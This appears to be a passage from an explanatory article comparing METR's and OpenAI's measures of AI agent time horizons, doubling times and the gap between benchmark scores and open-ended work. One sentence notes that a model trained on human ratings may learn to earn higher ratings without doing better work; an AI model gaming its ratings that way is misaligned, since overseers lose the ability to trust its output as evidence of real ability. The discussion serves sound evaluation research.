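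Part of the factor of 33 may come from whose time the companies estimate. METR times newcomers, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for staff who already know the project, OpenAI would give a much shorter time than METR for the same task. The real gap could then be a factor of two to seven. Naam's predictions are also based on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than on METR's direct measurements of each model.

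Using an 80% success rate may also make growth look slower than it is. Some requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, an objection Naam addresses in a response to critics. If one delegated task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon could then stay very short even as it got much better at long tasks.

OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks allow a different check. The table converts them into 50% horizons with METR's formula, assuming a typical task length of 2.8 hours. It uses a slope (β) of 0.67, similar to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, and a steeper slope of 1 as an alternative.

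| | Success rate | 50% horizon if β = 0.67 | 50% horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 28 minutes | 51 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 2.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Doubling time | | 3.1 months | 4.6 months |

The October horizon is far below the roughly one working week that GPT-6 Astra manages on METR's tasks. But the doubling time is close to METR's 3.6 months, as the optimistic view predicts. If both horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 18-fold gap between them amounts to a delay of about 15 months. The calculation is rough, since it relies on two data points and assumes that the mix of tasks did not change. If researchers did shift towards work that suits agents, the true doubling time is longer than calculated.

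The stronger argument for a lasting limit is that some work is hard to train models to do. Developers use automatic checks in reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, but they have no equivalent for judging the choice of a research direction, and it may take years to learn whether that choice was good. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it measured since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Benchmarks make the problem worse because developers can more easily improve abilities they can easily measure, so we should expect benchmark scores to rise faster than the abilities that benchmarks leave out.

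Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. He welcomed the new tasks and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had argued that benchmarks overstate usefulness because they measure what is easy to test. That argument is a reason to expect a persistent gap between scores and usefulness, but it does not imply that agents can never do open-ended work.

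Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. An agent that learns to check its assumptions while debugging might also check a suspicious experimental result. Developers can also train on human ratings, although these are slower and more expensive to collect than test results, and a model may learn to get higher ratings without doing better work. The improvement in test design over the past year suggests that some skill does carry over, or that developers have found other ways to train it.

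METR's evidence on SWE-bench changes weakly suggests that gains in test scores overstate gains on real work. The models' adjusted merge scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. But the uncertainty was large, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had been the best at their release.

To separate the two views, researchers would need to give successive models the same hard-to-check tasks for several years, and have experts grade the results alongside human work without knowing which is which. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Expert grading is slow, experts disagree, and their standards may rise as they get used to better work. Maintainers approved 68% of the human changes that projects had already accepted, which gives some idea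 of the noise. Graders of research plans will probably disagree more than maintainers do about a short code change, so it could take many graded plans to detect a real improvement of 10 or 15 points.
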